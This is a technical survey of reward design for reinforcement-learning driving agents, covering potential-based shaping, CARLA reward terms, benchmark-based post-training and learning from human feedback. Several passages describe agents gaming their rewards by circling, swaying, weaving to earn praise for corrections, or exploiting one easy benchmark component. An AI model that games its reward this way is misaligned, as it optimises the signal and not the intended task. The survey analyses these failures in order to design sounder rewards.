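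Ng and colleagues tested approximate potentials on a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. They also tested a potential half that size. On a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. According to the abstract of their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials like these can substantially reduce learning time.

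Wiewiora's result covers only tables of discrete states, for which he recommends setting the initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. A driving agent uses a neural network, and a designer cannot simply set its initial output to Φ in every situation. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help there, partly because Φ can use information missing from the agent's description of the state.

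A similar argument applies to the value function that PPO uses to compute advantages. Adding the shaping reward gives the same temporal-difference errors as adding Φ to the value estimates. If the estimates were already exact, shaping would leave the advantages unchanged. Shaping also doesn't help on average if λ = 1 and every drive runs to its end, because the shaping rewards from state s onward then add up to −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes in s. A potential helps PPO only where the agent relies on value estimates that are still wrong and Φ shifts them in the right direction.

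### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for instance by learning it from data. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recount that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to this case in 2012. The agent must receive

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where each potential is the one in force when the agent reached that state. The amount added for reaching s′ is then the amount subtracted on leaving it, and the sum still telescopes. If the code instead recomputes Φ(s) with the newer potential on leaving, the two amounts differ and the remainder stays in the return.

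Advice is often about actions, such as "brake here", rather than states. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. The leftover term then differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it picks the best action. Without this correction, it would choose a different action from the one that is best under R.

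A later method wrongly left out that correction. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn any advice into a changing potential, which the agent learns alongside its Q-values. Because they started the potential at zero, they concluded that the agent had nothing to add back. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent has to correct for the current potential, which is no longer zero once the agent has learned something. The error did not show up in the original experiments because they used only good advice. In one of them, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from top left to bottom right, and the advice was to go right or down.

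Behboudian and colleagues then added the correction. The added reward once again left the best policy unchanged, but good advice no longer made the agent learn faster. Their alternative uses advice to bias the agent's choice of actions at the start, rather than adding it to the reward, and gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy with misleading advice.

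### Shaping that fades out

A simpler method, which doesn't need a potential function, is to multiply an ordinary shaping reward by a weight that falls to zero during training. At the end the agent trains on R alone, so the best policy is again the one that is best under R.

But the agent still has to find that policy. With a lane reward of 0.02, circling earns more than arriving until the weight drops to about a half, which brings the lane reward below the threshold of 0.0101. An agent that has spent the first half of training learning to circle must then learn to arrive. If the training schedule has also reduced random exploration by then, the agent may keep circling even though it no longer gains anything by doing so. A slower fade gives the agent more time to adjust, but it also keeps circling more rewarding than arriving for longer. Bahrpeyma describes how the speed of such changes relates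 to the stability of learning as an unresolved question.

A potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged throughout training, so a designer can stop at any time. Fading out an added reward guarantees the same best policy only at the end of training.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem defines the best policy by its return under R, whatever R is. If R has no penalty for passing too close to cyclists, the best policy may do so, with or without a potential. This is a large gap in driving, where researchers write R themselves. A designer can't close it by expressing the missing penalty as a potential. A potential that falls near cyclists rises again once the car has passed, so the agent gets its loss back. Discounting reduces the later gain, but other shaping terms in the sum make up the difference.

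The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Parr notes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. When the destination is across the river, a potential based on straight-line distance leads an untrained agent into the same dead end as an ordinary distance reward. Distance along the road would be a better choice. Wiewiora warns that when an agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time it needs grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate of each place it visits and moves on to the next.

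The proof also doesn't automatically apply to modern training code. Bahrpeyma names replay buffers, value estimates that build on other estimates, and reward normalisation as features that affect whether the guarantee holds. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. This causes no trouble if the potential is fixed, but if it changes, the shaping rewards in old steps come from the old potential and don't cancel against newer ones. Storing R and the two states separately lets the code recompute F with the current potential.

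Normalisation rescales rewards to keep training stable. Dividing R + F by a constant is harmless. Subtracting the average reward shifts every step's reward by the same amount, which changes how long drives compare with short ones. Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a limit, can make an agent circle for reward again, as the bicycle did. Suppose each reward is limited to between −1 and 1, and a car 10 steps from its destination misses the exit, so that the distance by road jumps to 160 steps. The car should lose about 1.48, but clipping reduces the loss to 1. It then earns the full 1.48 back on its way round to the exit. Each missed exit therefore gives the car a net gain of about 0.48, and if the reward for arriving is only 0.5, the best policy is to keep missing the exit forever.

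### Potentials in driving, and how they compare

*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner, 2018) uses a potential in a planner for cars that must cooperate without communicating. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many sequences of actions and favours the promising ones. Each car has a desired speed and lane, and the potential rises as the car gets closer to them. Separate terms cover safety, efficiency and comfort.

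The planner can also choose a whole manoeuvre, such as overtaking, that lasts several steps. For a manoeuvre of τ steps, Kurzer and colleagues use

γ^τ Φ(state at the end) − Φ(state at the start)

which equals the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for the individual steps. The car therefore gains nothing from the way the planner divides the drive into manoeuvres. The planner does look ahead only to a fixed horizon, however. Unless it sets the potential to zero there, the final term remains, and the planner favours plans that leave the car near its desired speed and lane. That may well be useful, but it is a preference the designers added, and the invariance theorem does not cover it. Kurzer and colleagues compared their planner with one that had no multi-step manoeuvres, which tests the manoeuvres rather than the potential.

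*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) directly compares potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to run while following commands for speed and turning. All agents received the same basic reward. One group also received three hints as ordinary rewards on every step, for staying upright, keeping the body at a certain height, and keeping the legs symmetrical. A second group instead received the change in those scores from one step to the next, and a third received no hints. The researchers ran each version ten times and judged all of them on the basic reward alone.

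The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was easier to tune because the weights of the hints mattered much less. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a larger weight on an ordinary reward can change the best policy, while a larger weight on a potential changes only the starting guess. For driving, where designers combine many weighted terms, easier tuning may matter more than a small gain in learning speed, though results from a running robot don't show how large that benefit would be for cars.

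Jeon and colleagues also dropped the discount factor from the shaping reward because training was unstable with it. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent continued to discount its return, which technically gave up the guarantee. The discount can make the shaping reward negative even when the potential rises slightly. For example, if a positive potential rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.501 − 0.5, or about −0.004. Leaving out the discount removes this problem but amounts to adding an ordinary reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step.

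Leaving the discount factor γ out of the shaping term can change the best policy, even though with γ = 0.99 it changes the added reward by only a hundredth of the potential at each step. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for arriving, and its potential is 2 whenever it is in the lane centre and 0 once it has arrived. With γ in the shaping term, a centred car that circles forever has a shaped return of −2, and one about to arrive gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it arrives. Without γ there, circling gives 0 and arriving still gives −1, so the car keeps circling.

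## The reward terms engineers write for driving

As Li and colleagues note, driving researchers usually build a reward by adding up several weighted terms. They often add their hints directly instead of as potentials, so the size of each hint matters.

### The usual terms

Delavari and colleagues list key examples of CARLA papers that use each kind of term. The lists are not exhaustive, so the counts below show which terms are popular but not their exact shares. The example formulas, where v is the car's speed, come from designs that Knox and colleagues document and from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*.

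| Term | Papers listed | Example | Outcome or hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 72 | −10, once | Outcome |
| Speed | 59 | The smaller of v and 10 − v, in metres per second | Hint |
| Lane position | 38 | −(distance from lane centre ÷ lane width) | Hint |
| Heading | 31 | v × cos α, where α is the angle between car and lane | Hint |
| Reaching the goal | 26 | 1 or 100, once | Outcome |
| Steering | 21 | −0.5 × (steering angle in radians)² | Hint |
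| Progress | 14 | 1 per metre gained along the route | Arguable |
| Leaving the road | 9 | −40, once | Outcome |
| Breaking traffic rules | 7 | −10 for running a red light | Outcome |
| Distance to obstacles | 3 | 0.02 per metre ahead or behind, plus 0.1 per metre to the side | Hint |

The penalty for a collision is usually between 1 and 100. Terms that apply at every step are often between −1 and 1, although some designs use the speed itself as a reward, in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

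Collision terms are the most common, and the next three most common terms are all hints. Speed terms appear about four times as often as progress terms, even though a car can go fast in the wrong direction. The speed term in the table peaks at 5 metres per second. In another design, the reward increases with speed between 40 and 80 km/h, and others give the most reward at a "desired" speed that depends on the traffic.

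A progress reward is close to a potential-based term, as long as the car loses a point for each metre it moves away from its destination. However, the formula in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* would not penalise a car for turning round and losing the metres it had gained. The same missing penalty let the bicycle ride in circles.

Comfort is an outcome, because passengers feel it, but most designers measure it indirectly. Delavari and colleagues list 21 papers with a steering penalty and only four with a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel jerk but not the steering angle, which has to be large in a tight bend. Knox and colleagues count a penalty for not steering straight as shaping.

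Penalties for running a red light or driving on the sidewalk measure outcomes. One design also subtracts 100 when the car overlaps the oncoming lane, which Knox and colleagues count as a hint. That penalty would discourage a car from passing a parked lorry. Rewarding distance from other cars is a hint too, since keeping that distance usually prevents crashes but makes merging harder. But a penalty for passing a cyclist very closely could belong in the true reward, because a close pass frightens the cyclist even if nobody gets hurt.

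Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed contained shaping and that four did not. Some shaping terms are very specific, such as a penalty for having the turn signal on. Reward terms also vary by task. According to Li and colleagues, parking rewards focus on the car's final position and angle, racing rewards focus on progress and lap time, and some overtaking rewards have separate goals for leaving the lane, passing and returning.

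### A reward for a car that swayed

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent trained to drive through CARLA's simulated towns using a single front camera. The agent won the camera-only track of the CARLA challenge, a driving competition. Its reward started with two terms, one for speed and one for lane position.

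The speed term was 1 − |v_desired − v| ÷ 40, with speeds in km/h. The desired speed was normally 40 km/h, but it fell steadily to zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. The position term fell from 0 at the lane centre to −1 at the edge of the lane, 2 metres away. The drive ended with a reward of −1 if the car went past that edge, hit something, ran a red light or stopped for no reason.

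The trained cars swayed from side to side, because swaying near the lane centre earned almost as much as driving straight. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore added a penalty for pointing away from the direction of the lane. Knox and colleagues give the final formula as

r = speed term + 0.5 × position term + 0.5 × heading term

The heading term reaches −1 when the car points 10 degrees away from its path, or 25 degrees when it is turning at a junction. With these weights, driving 10 centimetres off centre reduces the reward by 0.025 per step, while pointing 2 degrees off reduces it by 0.1. The new term therefore greatly increased the penalty for small swaying movements.

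Toromanoff and colleagues tested the design by training agents with parts of it changed. Each agent trained for 20 million steps in one town, then drove each of ten city routes ten times. Each route had ten junctions. The test drives ended early only if the car left the road.

| Agent | Junctions crossed | Traffic lights obeyed | Pedestrians passed safely | Average angle to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
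| Full reward, 27 steering angles | 75.8% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 0.84° |
| Full reward, 9 steering angles | 74.4% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 0.88° |
| Full reward, agent chooses changes in steering | 64.5% | 98.7% | 85.1% | 1.64° |
| No heading term | 64.7% | 99% | 77.7% | 1.39° |
| Desired speed always 40 km/h | 50.3% | 31% | 42% | 1.51° |

Without the heading term, the car swayed more, and the share of junctions it crossed fell by about 10 percentage points. But an agent that had the heading term and chose changes in steering, rather than steering angles, swayed even more. So the reward was only one cause of the swaying, and how the actions were defined mattered at least as much.

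Fixing the desired speed at 40 km/h had the largest effect. That agent had to learn to brake from how its drives ended, and it ran 69% of the red lights, about as many as a car that ignored them would. Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that the speed term is important for learning to brake.

Fixing the desired speed, however, removed both the hint about when to slow down and the reward for waiting. A car standing at a red light earns 1 per step under the full reward, because its desired speed there is zero, but earns nothing if its desired speed is fixed at 40. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Rewarding a car for standing still is also risky, since some driving agents have learned to wait at green lights, as a later section describes.

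The successful agent also got a lot of help from its reward. Knox and colleagues call this reward "somewhat supervisory" because it trains the agent to drive at a target speed for each situation, calculated from simulator data that the agent cannot access during tests.

### The Roach reward

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, used the same kind of reward for Roach, an agent that learns to drive in CARLA and then teaches other agents that see only camera images. Roach itself sees a map-like view from above, which the simulator draws from its own exact data. It trains with PPO, takes ten steps a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its reward is the sum of these terms:

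| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − \|v − v_desired\| ÷ 6, in metres per second |
| Lane position | −0.5 × metres from the centre of the planned lane |
| Heading | −1 × angle to the lane, in radians |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command changes by more than 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Collision, red light or stop sign violation | −1 − v, and the drive ends |
| More than 3.5 metres off the route, or blocked for over 90 seconds | −1, and the drive ends |

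The collision penalty includes speed, so it is larger for faster crashes. Roach's weights also differ from those of Toromanoff and colleagues. Their reward penalizes being a metre off centre as much as pointing 5 degrees away from the lane, while Roach penalizes it as much as pointing 29 degrees away. Roach therefore penalizes heading errors less relative to position errors, but it has a separate penalty for steering changes, which Zhang and colleagues added to prevent swaying.

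Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls towards zero as the car nears anything the rules classify as an obstacle. These rules come from the hazard detector of CARLA's built-in autopilot, a simple driving program that Roach was meant to outperform.

Roach outperformed the autopilot overall, but the detector's mistakes also affected what it learned. The detector often treats vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach slows down for them on multi-lane freeways. The detector also covers only a sector of about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right, and Roach tends to collide after right turns. Zhang and colleagues say that the speed term helped training substantially, but they recommend a better detector or a reward without these rules.

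Roach's training also includes guidance outside the reward. When a drive ends in a collision, a separate term in the training objective pushes the actions of the last 100 steps towards slowing down. When it ends because the car got blocked, the term pushes them towards accelerating. This makes useful actions more likely without rewarding the agent for taking them.

Neither reward includes a term for reaching a destination. Roach gets a new destination whenever it arrives, and the car that Toromanoff and colleagues trained follows an endless route with random turns. In both cases a training drive continues until something goes wrong, so the agents learn to follow a route well for as long as possible.

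### What the formula leaves out

Ending a drive can reduce an agent's return more than the penalty that comes with it. If Roach drives perfectly, it earns 1 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.99 its future rewards are worth about 100. A crash at 6 metres per second brings a penalty of 7 and also ends the drive, which forfeits those future rewards, so the penalty is only about a fifteenth of the total loss.

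The original 2017 CARLA study is a more extreme case. Its reward adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number from 0 to 1. On that scale, the worst possible crash subtracts only as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the drive, so the car earns no more reward for progress. Just before the destination, little progress remains, so a crash there barely reduces the total reward.

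Engineers can also build a hint about how to drive into the rule for ending a drive. In the Toromanoff design, the drive ends when the car is 2 metres from the centre of its path, so the car cannot move over to pass an obstacle unless its route already includes a lane change. The position term alone would only slightly reduce the reward for moving over. Among the papers that Delavari and colleagues list, 58 end the drive at a collision, 38 at the goal and 29 when the car strays too far from its path or lane.

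The formula may also leave out how time limits are handled. *LeTS-Drive*, a system for driving through crowds, stops any training drive that reaches 120 seconds and does not use it to update its value function. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes the value estimates somewhat optimistic, since the agent never learns from drives that took too long.

At a given discount factor, the length of a time step determines how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses about 63% of its value over 100 steps. Those 100 steps last 3.3 seconds in a racing design that Knox and colleagues describe, 10 seconds in Roach, and 200 seconds in a design whose agent acts every two seconds. Another CARLA design, *CIRL*, uses a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, so a collision penalty of 100 counts for about 35 when the collision is one second away and about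 12 at two seconds.

Weights determine how much each term counts relative to the others, and they vary widely between designs. In one CARLA design, a car earns 5 for every tenth of a second at its ideal speed and loses 10 for a collision, so a collision cancels the reward from 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed. *LeTS-Drive* subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second that passes and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision. At a speed v of 5 metres per second, that penalty equals about seven hours of delay. Both comparisons leave out the effect of ending the drive, but they show why the size of a collision penalty means little without the other terms.

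Li and colleagues note that hand-set weights rarely transfer between tasks. Tuning them automatically often helps only a little, because agents may still favour the terms with the largest values. Some designers train a separate value function for each term. Others randomise the weights during training or use far fewer terms, as in CaRL, which is covered in a later section.

### How a reward changes what the network attends to

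*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the choice of reward terms also affects which parts of a scene a driving network uses. It compares three agents with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The network divides its input into 280 pieces, such as points on the road or the recent positions of other vehicles, and gives each piece a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 100%.

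| Reward | Terms | Attention to planned route | Attention to road layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | Basic terms, −0.2 for leaving the route, 0.2 for making progress | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | Minimal terms, 0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding, up to −0.2 when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away | 16.4% | 52.1% |

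The agents scored almost equally on a standard test, with accuracies of 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4%, so the differences in attention would not have been obvious from their scores. As expected, an agent with no reward for following a route largely ignored the route. However, the figures for the basic agent come from only three scenes, and it crashed in two of them.

The comparison between the other two agents uses 50 scenes of real traffic. Both had the same route and progress terms, but the complete agent gave the route half as much attention. Because attention shares must add up to 100%, adding reward terms can reduce the route's share even if the route reward stays the same.

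Benabdelouahad and colleagues also looked at calm moments, when no collision was likely. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving, the complete agent gave more attention to other road users than the minimal agent did, by 151% on average. They attribute this to the time-to-collision penalty, which they say trained the agent to keep monitoring other traffic. The average excludes the other ten scenes, which showed no difference or the opposite effect.

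The complete reward also added terms for comfort and speeding, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the time-to-collision penalty. It examined only one trained network per reward, and a second training run might have produced different attention. Even a reliable difference would show only where the network attends, not why it brakes or steers. Designers can still use attention measurements as a check. If an agent penalized for near-collisions gives nearby cars little attention, the penalty may not be working as intended.

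### Rewards after imitation training

Many newer systems use reinforcement learning only after an end-to-end driving model has learned to imitate expert drives. Such a model is a single network that turns camera images and other data into a planned path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods used to improve the model after imitation, including reinforcement learning.

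Designers often use a benchmark score directly as the reward. In the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the model produces one plan from recorded sensor data, and the benchmark simulates that plan for a few seconds with other road users that do not react to the car. Its score, PDMS, combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. An extended version adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and further comfort terms.

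Like the older rewards, these scores mix outcomes with hints. Time to collision and lane keeping are hints, but when a designer uses the score as the reward, the model is both trained and benchmarked on them. Other designers write their own weighted rules, such as one for how sharply a planned path may bend.

Many of these methods have the model propose several plans for the same scene, score each one and make the plans with above-average scores more likely. Each plan gets its score after a few simulated seconds rather than at the end of a long drive. But the model learns little from a scene where all its plans score about the same. This is common because a model trained by imitation tends to propose paths close to the ones it has seen. Designers often also penalise the model for moving too far from its imitation-trained version, which should limit how much a flawed reward can change its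 driving.

Yang and colleagues report that designers usually tune the weights by hand and don't always publish the rules for combining terms. The total score may rise because the model exploits one easy component, even though its overall driving doesn't improve. Fixed rules also tend not to capture whether a lane change looks natural or whether the car gives way at the right moment.

A high benchmark score is weaker evidence of good driving when the model has trained on that same score. It may also be a poor guide to performance on longer drives. In the results that Yang and colleagues collect, EvaDrive has the highest score on the first version of NAVSIM, 94.9, while AutoVLA scores 89.1. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark in which other traffic reacts to the car, AutoVLA does better, with a driving score of 79 to EvaDrive's 65. The two models differ in many ways, so their rewards may not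 explain the reversal, but planning well for a few seconds clearly does not guarantee driving well over a whole route.

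## Rewards from a person watching the agent drive

A person watching the car can quickly judge things that fixed rules tend to miss, such as whether a lane change looks natural, but the agent can learn from that judgement only if it is expressed as a number. Usually the person presses one button for good driving and another for bad, and the software records +1 or −1. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) call this explicit feedback. They contrast it with implicit feedback, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback, which comes from biological signals such as the brain's response to seeing an error.

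### Predicting the trainer's approval

A person cannot press a button ten times a second for hours, so most methods learn to predict the person's feedback. The best known is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2010) describe in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. TAMER pairs each button press with the state and action it seems to refer to, then fits a model Ĥ(s, a) to these examples. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

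TAMER relies on the trainer to have thought ahead, so the agent doesn't add up future approval. Someone who sees a car accelerate towards a queue disapproves at once, without waiting for a crash, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of 1,200 steps mattered. TAMER also doesn't use the true reward R, so the trainer's feedback replaces R instead of shaping it.

Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can climb one. These agents learned much faster at first than agents trained on the task reward R, but many of the R-trained agents eventually overtook them. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as "rich yet flawed" and the task reward as "poor yet flawless". Trainers make mistakes, get bored and often settle for mediocre behaviour.

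*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model of approval with a deep neural network that takes in images. After 15 minutes of feedback from trainers, who only had to recognise good play, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

### Adding approval to the task reward

When a task reward exists, a designer can use both signals. This approach is called TAMER+RL. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compare four ways of doing so, where Q is the agent's estimate of its return and β sets the influence of the human model:

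| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Train on R + βĤ |
| Q augmentation | Use Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to update Q |
| Action biasing | Use Q + βĤ to choose actions, but leave the updates alone |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action Ĥ favours; otherwise let the agent choose |

In the 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the human weight by 0.98 after every episode in all of these methods except Q augmentation. This halves the weight about every 34 episodes and leaves less than a ten-thousandth of it after 500, so the agent ends up pursuing R alone.

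Only the first method is reward shaping in the sense used here, and it did worst in the 2012 comparison. It helped on mountain car but made no significant difference on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, even at the best β that Knox and Stone tried. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. They steer the agent towards actions the trainer likes, but the agent still learns the value of those actions under R. With reward shaping, the trainer's approval becomes part of the value estimates, and the agent has to unlearn it as β decreases.

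The 2010 study also turned approval into a potential by scoring each state by its most approved action. Adding the discounted change in a potential to the reward cannot alter the best policy. This method had the least effect of the eight in the study. A potential needs information about which states are better than others, but Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's feedback gives little information about this and instead shows which action is better in a given state.

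A fixed fading schedule is designed for a person who trains the agent first and then leaves. To let the trainer step in at any time, Knox and Stone made β depend on the agent's situation. β rises in situations similar to those the person has recently commented on, and decays once the comments stop. A trainer who had just coached a car through roundabouts would influence it there but hardly at all on a motorway. In tests with only three runs per condition, agents trained this way earned more reward than agents without a trainer.

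DQN-TAMER trains two agents side by side, one on the task reward and one on human feedback. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), it acts on a weighted average of their policies. Like action biasing, this keeps human feedback out of the task reward. Reducing the weight on the feedback-trained policy to zero would leave only the policy trained on the task reward.

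### Late, rare and inconsistent feedback

People need time to react. Deep TAMER assumes that a button press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. The error for each past step then counts in proportion to how much of the window the step covers:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the feedback and w is the probability that it refers to that step. At ten steps a second, one press is spread over 38 steps, each with a weight of about 0.026. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 32 metres in that time, so a press meant for one late touch of the brakes also penalises the good steering before it. The agent needs many presses on different drives to separate the late braking from the good steering. A narrower window penalises fewer steps that were driven well, but may miss the mistake if the trainer reacts slowly.

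Feedback is also rare, so Warnell and colleagues store each piece of feedback with the steps it may refer to and keep training on these examples while the trainer gives none.

Some of the feedback is simply wrong. A method called Advise treats each press as a vote on whether an action was right, and assumes that the trainer is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" votes than "wrong" ones, the agent takes the probability that it is right to be

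C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a trainer is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), one vote for an action gives an 80% probability that the action is right. The probability rises to 94% with a lead of two votes over those against it, and to 98% with a lead of three. At C = 0.5, it stays at 50% regardless of the number of votes. The formula assumes the trainer's mistakes are random, so it doesn't help with a trainer who consistently dislikes a safe manoeuvre.

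### Praise depends on how well the agent already drives

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. A "bad" dog walked through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had.

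The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The ratings of that round's first step show how people judged the same action by dogs with different histories.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | If people judge by a fixed standard | If people judge by change alone | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Same in every row | Positive | 9.8 |
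| Alright | Same in every row | Zero | −18.3 |
| Good | Same in every row | Negative | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't, so a fixed standard doesn't explain their feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is better modelled as an advantage, a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. This doesn't fully match the results, because people punished the alright dog even though it had not got worse and its advantage was zero. The ratings for the alright and good dogs also did not differ significantly. The participants seem to have judged partly by improvement and partly by how far the dog still was from the best route.

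A driving instructor does much the same. When a learner who used to stop with a jolt starts braking a little earlier, the instructor praises them, but a month later the instructor complains about the same braking.

This causes trouble if the agent adds up the feedback as reward. Suppose that a trainer's feedback is exactly the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and that the trainer keeps up with the agent's current policy π. The average feedback in any state is then

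Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

The trainer compares each agent with its own usual driving, so the feedback would average zero for both a careful agent and a reckless one. The total feedback therefore cannot show which policy is better.

Agents can also exploit the way real trainers give feedback. Trainers tend to give less feedback as the agent improves, so a car that stays in the lane centre soon earns nothing for it. If the car drifts out and comes back, the trainer may praise the correction. Unless the trainer punishes the drift at least as much as they reward the correction, the car earns more by weaving than by driving straight, just as the bicycle earned more by circling. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, earlier research found that agents often fall into such cycles when they treat human feedback as reward.

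COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback where PPO would use its computed advantage. Each press gives feedback f, which changes the policy's parameters in proportion to f × ∇ log π(a|s). If f accurately estimates the advantage, training converges to a local optimum. The policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback, so trainers can stop praising behaviour that the agent has mastered.

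COACH assigns each press to an action about 0.2 seconds earlier, and a fading memory called an eligibility trace passes some of the credit to earlier actions. The trainer can choose a short trace to reward a single turn or a long one to reward a whole manoeuvre. At the robot's 30 decisions a second, the short trace loses half its strength in under half a second and the long one in almost four minutes.

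MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers trained the robot, so this was a demonstration rather than a trial with ordinary users.

In one test, a robot trained with TAMER unlearned a behaviour because the trainer praised it. The robot had received many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and some for driving towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer pressed the reward button once. TAMER had treated the single press as a lower score for staying still, so that action now scored below driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

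COACH has the opposite weakness, so a trainer who judges by a fixed standard would suit TAMER better. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that, with simulated feedback, whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback matches their assumptions.

### Penalising the moment of takeover

The evidence so far comes from games, small control problems and a slow indoor robot. Driving researchers often use a simpler signal, where the person takes the controls when the agent does something dangerous. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) prefer these takeovers to scoring, which they say demands too much of the trainer.

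Their agent loses 10 points on the first step of each takeover:

shaped reward = R − 10 × [the human is in control now and was not on the previous step]

The remaining steps of the takeover carry no penalty, because the person is now driving and the agent is not responsible for the states that follow. The total penalty is therefore the same whether the takeover lasts half a second or five seconds.

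The penalty is −10, the same as for a collision. It replaces the collision penalty that the agent doesn't receive when a person prevents a crash. Without it, the record would contain a dangerous approach followed by a successful drive.

The training software stores the penalty with the person's action, not the one the agent was about to take, which lowers the estimated value of the person's correct response. Wu and colleagues intend the penalty to mark the state as one to avoid, and the value estimates carry it back to the agent's earlier actions. With their discount factor of 0.95 and ten steps a second, about 60% of the penalty remains one second before the takeover. A separate term in the training objective pulls the policy towards the person's action, so the agent still learns what to do if it gets into that state again.

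### The optimality theorem

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. The proof tries to write the penalty as a change in potential:

Φ(s) = −10/γ if s is unacceptable, and 0 otherwise

When the car moves from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is −10, which matches the penalty. When it moves between two acceptable states, the difference is 0, which matches the lack of a penalty.

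The proof omits the step on which the car returns to an acceptable state. On that step the formula gives 0 + 10/0.95, or about +10.5, which cancels the penalty after one step of discounting. A true potential-based term would therefore return the 10 points once the danger had passed, but the reward that Wu and colleagues used never does. If the person corrects the car so quickly that it never enters the unacceptable state, the formula gives no penalty. In both cases the proof does not cover the reward in their experiments, even with a perfectly reliable human.

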